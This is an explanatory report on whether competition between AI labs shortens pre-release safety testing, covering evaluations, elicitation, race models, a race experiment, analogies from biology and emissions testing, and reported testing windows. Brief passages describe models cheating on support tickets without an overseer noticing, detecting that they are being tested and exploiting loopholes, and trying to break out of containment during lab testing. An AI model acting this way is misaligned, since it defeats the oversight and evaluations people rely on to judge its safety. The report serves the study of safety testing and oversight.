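# Competition and safety testing before AI model releases: does pressure cut it, and do later models inherit the cuts?

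## What labs test before releasing a model, and how testing can be cut

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test a new model for dangers before releasing it to the public. They test what a person could do with the model's help, such as break into a company's network or make a biological weapon, and what the model might do unasked, such as deceive the people it works for. The companies run most of these tests themselves, as Business Standard reported in a November 2026 overview, and they do so while racing one another to release models. People who follow the industry disagree over whether the race makes companies test less and, if it does, how that affects later models.

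An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results inform decisions about whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards to release with it. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests, so the claim can be no more reliable than those tests.

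### From checkpoint to release

During training, a company saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. Testers who use an early checkpoint have more time, but the company keeps training the model, so the public gets a different version from the one they tested. If testers wait for the final checkpoint, they can test the version that will be released, but they have to rush.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (version of 9 May 2025) describes them in some detail. For biology, Google gave the model multiple-choice questions and had specialists judge its open-ended answers about the steps towards a weapon. For hacking, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In a further set of challenges testing the skills needed for a real attack,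 it solved 4 of the 12 set at the level of an experienced professional. Google used a computer to mark the multiple-choice answers a hundred times over. The work done by people is slower, and it included both the specialists' judging and checking samples of the runs for formatting faults and signs that the model had cheated.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or break its safeguards. It takes time because a good attacker adapts. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's observation that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. For its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive snapshots of the model in four phases from early March to late June, and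 had the full iPhone app only in the last phase. Each weakness that red-teamers find creates more work, because the company has to fix it and someone has to attack the fixed version.

Testers also need to examine a model both with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which the research group FAR.AI published in early 2025, reports a small trial that shows why. The researchers measured weapons-related chemistry knowledge with harmless-looking questions, then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, scored about the same on knowledge (70–75% correct), but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have missed this difference, and testing only refusals would not have shown how much o1 could reveal if someone broke its safeguards.

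Alignment tests check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and whether it can hide doing so. In one Google test, the model handles customer-support tickets and can clear more of them by cheating if an overseer does not catch it. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five such stealth challenges. OpenAI evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, before its own employees used the model, and the evaluation could have blocked that use. Testing this early makes sense for a model that could do damage inside the company before any public release.

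Labs also give people and organisations outside the company access to test their models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access covers checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers. Outsiders need time to learn systems of that size before they can find much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI asks assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish. Outside testing is growing, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

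At Google, an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the data and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. OpenAI concedes that its newer requirements slow its releases, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

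A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Not every release gets a full card. OpenAI's list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, includes GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Testing can also continue after a model is first offered to users. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models in a preview and planned to keep testing them before making them more widely available.

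### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safe

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It matters because success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, while failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. A company that declares a dangerous ability absent is relying on such failures, so weak elicitation can make a model seem safer than it is.

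If a model completes a hacking task in one try out of ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will most likely record a failure. But a criminal with an account can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Google's test of AI research ability shows how much a score can change when a model is allowed several attempts. The test, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. Google left out two that needed internet access and scaled the scores against a good human-written solution. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) recounts that Google first gave the model one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The card of 9 May gives 0.73 and says Google recalculated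 the result using METR's methodology. The model was the same in both cases, and Google still concluded that it was below the level of concern. That may be right, but Google's discussion of the test doesn't say what score would have reached that level, so readers can't tell how close 0.73 was. Google also kept the remark that the model reaches on average 10–30% of expert performance, which fits the single-attempt score but seems inconsistent with the new one.

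Stein-Perlman gives other examples, which he calls cherry-picked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's own test on part of the same benchmark, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities. Weak elicitation therefore removes the grounds for calling a model safe, without showing that the model is dangerous.

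A company can allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities by setting its alert threshold far below the level it fears, so that even an underestimate triggers it. Google says it does this. A company can also push the model as hard as possible when measuring ability. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and safety tests at the lowest setting, because that is how most people use the model. These settings are a sound choice, but the capability results may not be a true upper bound, since users may find tools and tricks that OpenAI did not try.

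### The ways testing can shrink

A company can cut one part of this work and leave the rest alone, so "less testing" can mean at least seven different things.

A company can cut testing by allowing fewer days for it. The testing window is the time between testers getting access to a model and its release, and much of the evidence on particular models comes from reports of shrinking windows. The company can also keep the same number of days but assign fewer staff, or keep both the same and settle for weaker elicitation.

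A lab can test an earlier checkpoint than the one it releases. When Google replaced the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with one labelled 05-06, it repeated some of the hacking tests and a child-safety check. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, AI research and deception, the new version's results are listed as "N/A", and Google inferred from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. This inference relies on the low alarms just described and on an assumption that abilities grow fairly smoothly between rounds of tests. If both hold, Google lost little by skipping the repeats, but this procedure would miss a sudden jump in ability.

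A company can shut external testers out before release. They may still test the model afterwards, as the security firm Gray Swan does with each new release for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but by then the public has the model. A company can also let everyone test in full but give nobody the power to delay the release, so even an alarming result doesn't change the date. An early example of a body with that power is the joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI described in 2023, through which OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, starting with GPT-4. Finally, a company can decline to publish its test results.

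Outsiders can see some of these cuts far more easily than others. A missing system card is obvious within a day, and testers sometimes tell journalists how long they had. Hardly anyone outside the lab can tell how many people worked on the tests or how good the prompts were. The public record will therefore tend to cover testing time and published documents, even if other cuts do more harm.

The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of how much testing was done, and probably a poorer one than it used to be. Companies now test throughout development, according to Business Standard, so a short final testing period may follow months of earlier checks. They have also automated a good deal of the work. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, one model plays the user and responds to the tested model's replies, and OpenAI continuously runs teams of its strongest models that try to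 break out of the environments it uses for containment. Work that once took a tester a week may now take an afternoon. Automated testing has its own weaknesses, however. For example, a model acting as judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions. A fall from weeks to days is therefore a reason to ask what the testers did, but it doesn't by itself show that testing was cut.

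A company can also cut testing for reasons unrelated to competition. Ryan reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access, because the tests had become hazardous.

### Untested and unpublished

When a lab doesn't publish a test, outsiders can easily assume that nobody ran it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. The card came three weeks after the release, and one governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In that first version, dated 16 April, Google said it had run evaluations before release, including tests of dangerous capabilities. It gave no results for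 those tests but promised a report soon. By 9 May, the card included the results.

The April card says the evaluations took place "prior to release", which would mean Google had tested the model by then but had not published the results. The May version omits those words from the same sentence. An editor may have just tidied the text, but nobody outside Google can tell from the card which dangerous-capability tests the company had finished on the day it released the model to the public.

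External reviewers sometimes see material that the public does not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement with some of its internal monitoring results, and METR also drew on five passages that the public version leaves out. Anyone judging Anthropic's work from the public version would have underrated it.

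Not reporting on safety tests is still harmful. Outsiders cannot catch errors in unpublished results, such as a score of 0.15 that should be 0.72, and they cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it without publishing the results. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found no reported safety evaluation for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but DeepSeek may have run evaluations that it did not report.

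### Three separate claims

The dispute about racing and testing is over three claims. The first is that competition makes companies test less. The second is that when a company skips tests on a fairly harmless model, it or its rivals become more likely to under-test later, more dangerous ones. This increased likelihood is called the precedent effect. The third is that a rushed release can provoke a backlash, meaning a hostile reaction by the public, press, customers, staff or governments, and that this restores testing by giving companies more to lose from under-testing.

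Each of these can be true or false without the others. Competition might shorten testing for each model separately, without the cuts for one model affecting the next. A cut might carry over to later models even though no rival prompted it, for example if Anthropic never resumed the internet-connected tests it stopped for safety reasons. A backlash might lead a company to publish system cards again but leave its elicitation as weak as before. All three could also be true of one company within a year or two, if it rushes a model out, treats the shorter testing as normal for the next, and lengthens it again after something goes wrong in public.

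## Why competition might reduce testing, and why it might not

Testing a model takes time, and if a lab spends longer on it than its rivals, they may reach customers first. The lab has a reason to cut testing if it expects to lose more by being late than by releasing a badly tested model. Researchers have studied this trade-off using mathematical models, an experiment, and records from industries outside AI.

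### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

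A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

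Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and four in five races end in disaster.

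More information usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk when neither team knows any team's capability, a risk of one in three when each knows only its own, and about 42% when both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to respond. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low.

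Adding rivals doesn't always raise the risk either. If each team knows only its own capability and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% at μ = 5. In this version only weak teams take risks, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak.

When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or drop its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would prefer to undercut it. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being undercut, and one who is barely ahead has to stay close to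 zero.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to the model's case where nobody knows any team's capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores, which puts them nearer to the case where every team's capability is public. But the harmful information in the model is about capability, so the model is not a reason for labs to keep their testing procedures secret.

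The model fits testing poorly in some ways. Its variable s covers every precaution a team might take, not just testing. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone, whereas AI companies release one AI model after another and share a market, and a failure may hurt the company responsible far more than its rivals.

### Two labs and the cost of a failure

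A smaller example, with invented figures, comes closer to the decision a lab faces before a release. Two labs have similar models nearly ready. If one releases first, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If they release together, each earns 5. Each lab can test fully or cut its testing short, and a lab that cuts its testing short releases before one that doesn't. Short testing raises the chance of a serious failure after release from 2% to 12%, and a failure costs the lab L. Both labs release whatever happens.

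One lab's expected result is then:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests fully | 5 − 0.02L | 0 − 0.02L |
| Lab tests briefly | 10 − 0.12L | 5 − 0.12L |

Cutting the tests earns the lab 5 more whatever its rival does: 10 instead of 5 if the rival tests fully, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. But it also adds 0.10 × L to the expected cost of failure. Cutting the tests is therefore the better choice for the lab when 0.10 × L is less than 5, which means L is below 50.

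When L = 20, each lab can expect 4.6 if both test fully. Either could raise its own payoff to 7.6 by cutting its tests, leaving the other with −0.4, so both cut and each ends up with 2.6. Neither gains a lead, and both carry the higher risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When L is above 50, each lab does better by testing fully, whatever its rival does. At L = 60, a lab whose rival tests fully can expect 3.8 if it does the same and 2.8 if it cuts its tests. If its rival cuts tests, it can expect −1.2 if it tests fully and −2.2 if it cuts too. Both labs therefore test fully, even though they compete as hard as before.

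In this example the threshold is 50, which is the gain from speed (5) divided by the added chance of failure (0.10). To reach it, a single release would have to put at risk five times what a lab earns by winning alone. A company with a large existing business could lose 50, but a start-up may not have that much to lose.

L also includes only the lab's own losses from a failure. If a criminal uses a model to harm strangers who can't recover damages from the lab, L excludes the strangers' losses. The lab's losses could therefore be well below the threshold even when everyone's combined losses are far above it.

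The decision also depends on the lab's own estimate of the added risk. A lab that believes short testing raises the chance of failure only from 2% to 3% will cut its tests unless a failure would cost it 500. That estimate may be wrong, and the lab might have found this out from the tests it skipped.

The outcome also depends heavily on how much the second lab earns. If it earns 3 instead of 0, a lab whose rival rushes gains only 2 by rushing too, so it rushes only if L is below 20. A lab whose rival tests fully still rushes if L is below 50. When L is between 20 and 50, one lab rushes and the other tests fully, so competition might reduce testing at some companies but not others in a market where latecomers can still earn money.

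### What players did in an experimental race

The example assumes that labs calculate perfectly, which people don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff that round, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the rival played Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

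The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it. But anyone who won or tied could then have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe moves they had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two sets of predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither, and Unsafe play was almost identical at 60% and 90%.

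This fits poorly with the idea of a threshold. Among the four simple strategies the researchers analysed, those in equilibrium at 60% start with an Unsafe move, while the only one in equilibrium at 90% starts Safe and then copies the rival. Players should have changed their behaviour somewhere in between, much as the two labs should at L = 50, but they didn't. They may not have worked this out, and a company with finance staff might do better. The researchers added the 10% level later, and the paper reports the result inconsistently. According to one caption, there was more Unsafe play at the two higher levels than at 10%, but the regressions show the opposite.

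The findings the paper emphasises come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest finding is that when a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The size of this effect depends on the regression used. A simpler regression gives 2.3 times. The preregistered one, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives only 1.3 times and just misses the usual standard of significance. The larger estimate may therefore partly reflect pairs in which both players chose Unsafe all along, rather than one player responding to the other. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it in later rounds, though this became statistically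 marginal once the researchers accounted for the previous round.

The results only partly support the title's claim about falling behind. When both players had just played Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But when a player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to a slight tendency for players further ahead to choose Unsafe more often.

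Every participant in the experiment had a rival and played under the same competitive rules, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, not labs. They had no customers or regulators to worry about, and a setback hurt only the player. The experiment does offer some evidence that people in a race match what their rivals do, even when the risk falls on themselves.

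### Rushed proteins and lenient garages

One has to look outside AI to compare people who race with people who don't. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. The scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. This makes quality unusually easy to measure, without guessing it from citation counts.

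Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted attention with those at the 10th. The proteins expected to attract more attention were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

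Because promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, Hill and Stein used publicly funded "structural genomics" teams, whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, as a comparison group. These teams publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. The two groups did work of similar quality on proteins likely to attract little attention, but the gap in quality widened as the expected attention grew. Using the publicly funded teams as a baseline, Hill and Stein found that competition cut the time spent on promising structures by more than four months, about a fifth of the usual time, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

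When Hill and Stein simply compared proteins that turned out to be in a race with those that didn't, the difference in quality was close to zero. They suggest that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, while the data record only the races that took place. That is plausible, but it means their result on quality rests on indirect comparisons, which is a weakness. A survey experiment in the study supports the result and is its closest parallel to a lab cutting its tests. Researchers in several fields who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster on it and ran fewer quality checks.

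If AI labs behave the same way, they will rush most on the models they expect to matter most. In biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the structures, at a cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. But an AI lab can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

Unlike the biologists, who were checking their own work, private garages in New York State check other people's cars for excess emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. This pleases the owner and may bring in years of repair work.

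Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a garage was associated with a 0.07 percentage point rise in its pass rate. Because only 7% of cars fail, that rise amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Leniency kept increasing until a garage had about six rivals nearby.

Bennett and colleagues checked whether something other than competition could explain the pattern. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were close. The effect of nearby competitors was also strong for older cars, whose tests are easier to fake, and close to zero for models from 2001 on. It is hard to do much better than these checks without an experiment. Newly opened garages, which have few loyal customers and often go out of business, responded to nearby rivals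 more strongly than established ones did. This fits the two-lab example, where a company with little to lose has the most reason to cut corners.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a garage that passes a dirty car gives the owner what the owner wants, whereas few people want an AI model that fails. They may well want a model sooner, though, or one that refuses less often. Emissions tests are more like outside testing of AI. Accountants call it "audit shopping" when clients look for the most lenient auditor, and a lab that chooses its own external testers could do the same, particularly if the testers compete for its business.

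Research on AI companies themselves provides less evidence about cause and effect. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examined public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and described how faster development can leave less time for safety checks and reduce reviewers' influence over decisions. Frimpong adds that some organisations may withstand the pressure. But all four companies face competition, so the study can't compare them with companies that don't. Reports of shortened testing at particular labs have the same limitation, since nobody knows how long those labs would have tested without rivals.

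Many experts are still worried about competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance that competition leads to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years at 16.6%. They thought practical countermeasures would reduce that chance to 10% or less. These are opinions, and the question was partly circular, because the definition the experts were rating already described competition as raising the risk of unsafe releases.

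### Why a lab might test fully anyway

People who doubt that competition cuts testing often argue that customers reward testing. A hospital or bank that builds a service on an AI model loses money when the model misbehaves, so it will pay for a reliable one, and the lab that tests more wins the contract. There is evidence for this view in other industries. Bennett and colleagues themselves cite studies that link competition to better-stocked supermarkets and better health outcomes. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made the related point about the race model that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world at all.

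In the two-lab example, if full testing improves the product enough to make a release worth 2 more to the lab, rushing gains only 3, and the threshold falls from 50 to 30. If testing adds 5 or more, no lab would rush. The argument is strong for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or lost files. It is much weaker for a model that helps somebody build a weapon. The hospital doesn't suffer from that and may never hear of it, so it has little reason to pay extra for the tests that would have caught it. Similarly, New York drivers got quick, friendly service, but the air got dirtier. Tests for rare and severe dangers may therefore shrink even if customers reward reliability.

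Insurers could fill part of this gap, since an insurer who has to pay for a failure wants to know how likely it is. But insurance doesn't automatically raise L. If the insurer can see how thoroughly a lab tests and charges accordingly, the lab pays for its added risk through the premium, which is roughly equivalent to bearing the loss itself. This would help with a lab that ignores unlikely losses, because it would have to pay the premium every year. An insurer could also refuse to cover a lab that hasn't tested. But if the insurer can't see the testing and charges every lab the same, insurance makes rushing more attractive. For example, a lab that would lose 60 from a failure falls below the threshold if insurance covers 30 of it. Insurers would also mostly pay for harm that a company is legally liable for, so this argument depends on the law.

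Another reply is that a leader has time to spare for testing. The race model supports this, since a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. In the two-lab example, if one lab is so far ahead that it would release first even after full testing, it earns 10 either way. Rushing would only add risk, so it should test fully however small L is. The lab behind has no reason to rush either, because it comes second whatever it does. Labs are tempted to rush only when the lead is shorter than the time they could save by cutting tests. If cutting tests saves two months, a three-month lead removes the temptation, but a three-week lead doesn't. The leader also has to know that it has this lead, because people hurry even when they only suspect they have rivals, as the structural biologists showed.

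Anthropic goes further, arguing that competition can spread good testing rather than reduce it. In what it calls a "race to the top", a leading company publicly adopts a demanding safety practice, and its rivals feel pressure to copy it so as not to look careless. This also gives a safety-minded company a reason to compete at the frontier, since others are unlikely to copy a company that has fallen far behind.

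As it stands, the two-lab example doesn't allow for this. Below the threshold, a lab does best by rushing whatever its rival does, so a careful lab loses the market. For the argument to work, a lab has to suffer some penalty for being visibly less careful than its rival, even if nothing goes wrong. Staff might leave, for instance, or a large customer might object. Call this penalty R, and take L = 20. Against a careful rival, rushing gains 5 and adds 2 in expected failure costs, so a lab will test fully if R is more than 3. Against a rival that also rushes, neither lab looks less careful than the other, so R is zero and rushing is still the better choice.

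So there are now two stable outcomes, one where both labs test fully and one where neither does, and a company that moves first can determine which one occurs. If it commits to full testing, its rival does best to follow. The experiment partly supports this, since players who matched Unsafe moves also tended to turn safer after a rival's Safe move. But R depends on what outsiders can see. A rival can easily copy a published policy or a system card while spending less time on elicitation, which hardly anyone outside the lab can check. Labs under pressure to match a leader would then publish similar documents but do quite different amounts of testing.

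Companies have clearly copied one another to some extent in the documents they publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts to manage risk are still voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So companies were running tests and acting on the results even while competing. These facts don't show how much more they would have tested without rivals.

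The simplest reply is that failures are expensive. A serious one can bring lawsuits, lost contracts and new laws, and a backlash can push L higher. If L is above 50, competition does no harm to testing. But a lab's choice depends on the loss it expects. If only half of all failures are ever traced to the model that caused them, a failure that would cost 80 when traced has an expected cost of 40, which is below 50, so the lab rushes. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond that point a worse disaster doesn't deter it more. The players who ignored the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk give another reason not to rely on high costs alone.

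Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities may therefore go unnoticed. This could raise the threshold above which a lab chooses full testing. If full testing can bring the risk down only to 6%, and short testing still leaves it at 12%, then a lab that rushes adds six points of risk instead of ten. It will now cut its tests unless it would lose more than 83 from a failure. A lab could look for better tests, but this would take more time and so increase what it loses by being careful. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Labs have the same difficulty in estimating L, because solid evidence of how much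 they would lose from a failure may appear only after one happens.

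## What is known about testing time and effort from GPT-4 to 2026

The best-known report of a lab cutting its tests appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's work told the newspaper that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had up to six months. At the time of the report, OpenAI was about to release o3, a model designed for harder reasoning problems. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reported that testers had less than a week with it.

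Windows Central also relays a claim from someone who knew about the GPT-4 tests that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. A one-week test would probably have missed them. Testers would find the same capabilities faster in a later model because they would know to look for them on the first day. But knowing about those capabilities wouldn't help them find new ones, which are more likely in a model built for harder problems.

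The newspaper's sources also criticised how OpenAI used its testing time. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on specialised data) and test these customised versions to see what a would-be weapon-maker could get out of them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini mentions that GPT-4o could solve one biology task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for newer models. According to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping its promise. Without fine-tuning, tests reveal less of what a model can do, and extra days wouldn't fix that unless OpenAI used them for fine-tuning. A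 former member of the technical staff also criticised OpenAI for testing earlier checkpoints than the ones it released.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. It said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on testing for severe dangers. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini under that version, after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither reached the "High" threshold in any of the three categories OpenAI tracks.

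OpenAI did put o3 through its formal process. In its replies, the company disputes that the testing got worse, but it doesn't really dispute that the testing got shorter, and it more or less concedes this in its point about automation.

### One week or ten for GPT-4o

The comparison between six months and a few days may not be like for like, because the two figures may count different kinds of testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. But OpenAI's outside red-teamers had been testing the model since early March. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, puts their work before the 13 May launch at about two and a half months. GPT-4o's testing time could therefore be correctly reported as one week or about ten weeks,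 depending on which work was counted.

GPT-4's six months are probably comparable to the longer of these figures. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but did not say how long each of them had. The days reported for o3 seem more comparable to the final week of GPT-4o's testing. If so, the Financial Times comparison exaggerates the fall in testing time. Testing time probably still fell, since o3's testers complained about how little they had.

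The evidence that GPT-4o got a single week of testing includes an account from OpenAI as well as complaints. A representative of the company's preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this wasn't the best way to do it. To prepare for the rush, the team began dry runs a few weeks ahead and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

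In April the representative and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The tests were therefore more than a formality, because an alarming result could have changed which version the public got. However, the fallback plan could not protect against a danger that a week of testing would miss.

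Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought and invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allocating more time in future.

### How long external testers had

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's own team got more time, but they can track how long external testers had, because the testers or the companies often publish it. Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect them from system cards and testers' reports and then checked some by hand. METR's own pages match the entries for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The government bodies in the table are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio is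 a biosecurity organisation.

| Model and release | Reported testing window | Who reported it | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Financial Times, via The Decoder | How long testers had a near-final version |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" for outside groups | Google, via miclchen | The number of weeks |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of Preparedness tests; about ten weeks of red-teaming | Washington Post, via Sun Journal; miclchen | How long each red-teamer had |
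| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days for METR | METR, via miclchen | OpenAI's own testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week for most of METR's work | METR, via miclchen | Anthropic's own testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | A week for METR | METR | The final version, since METR had an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | Days; 15 days; three weeks | Financial Times, via The Decoder; OpenAI and METR, via miclchen | Which testers had only days |
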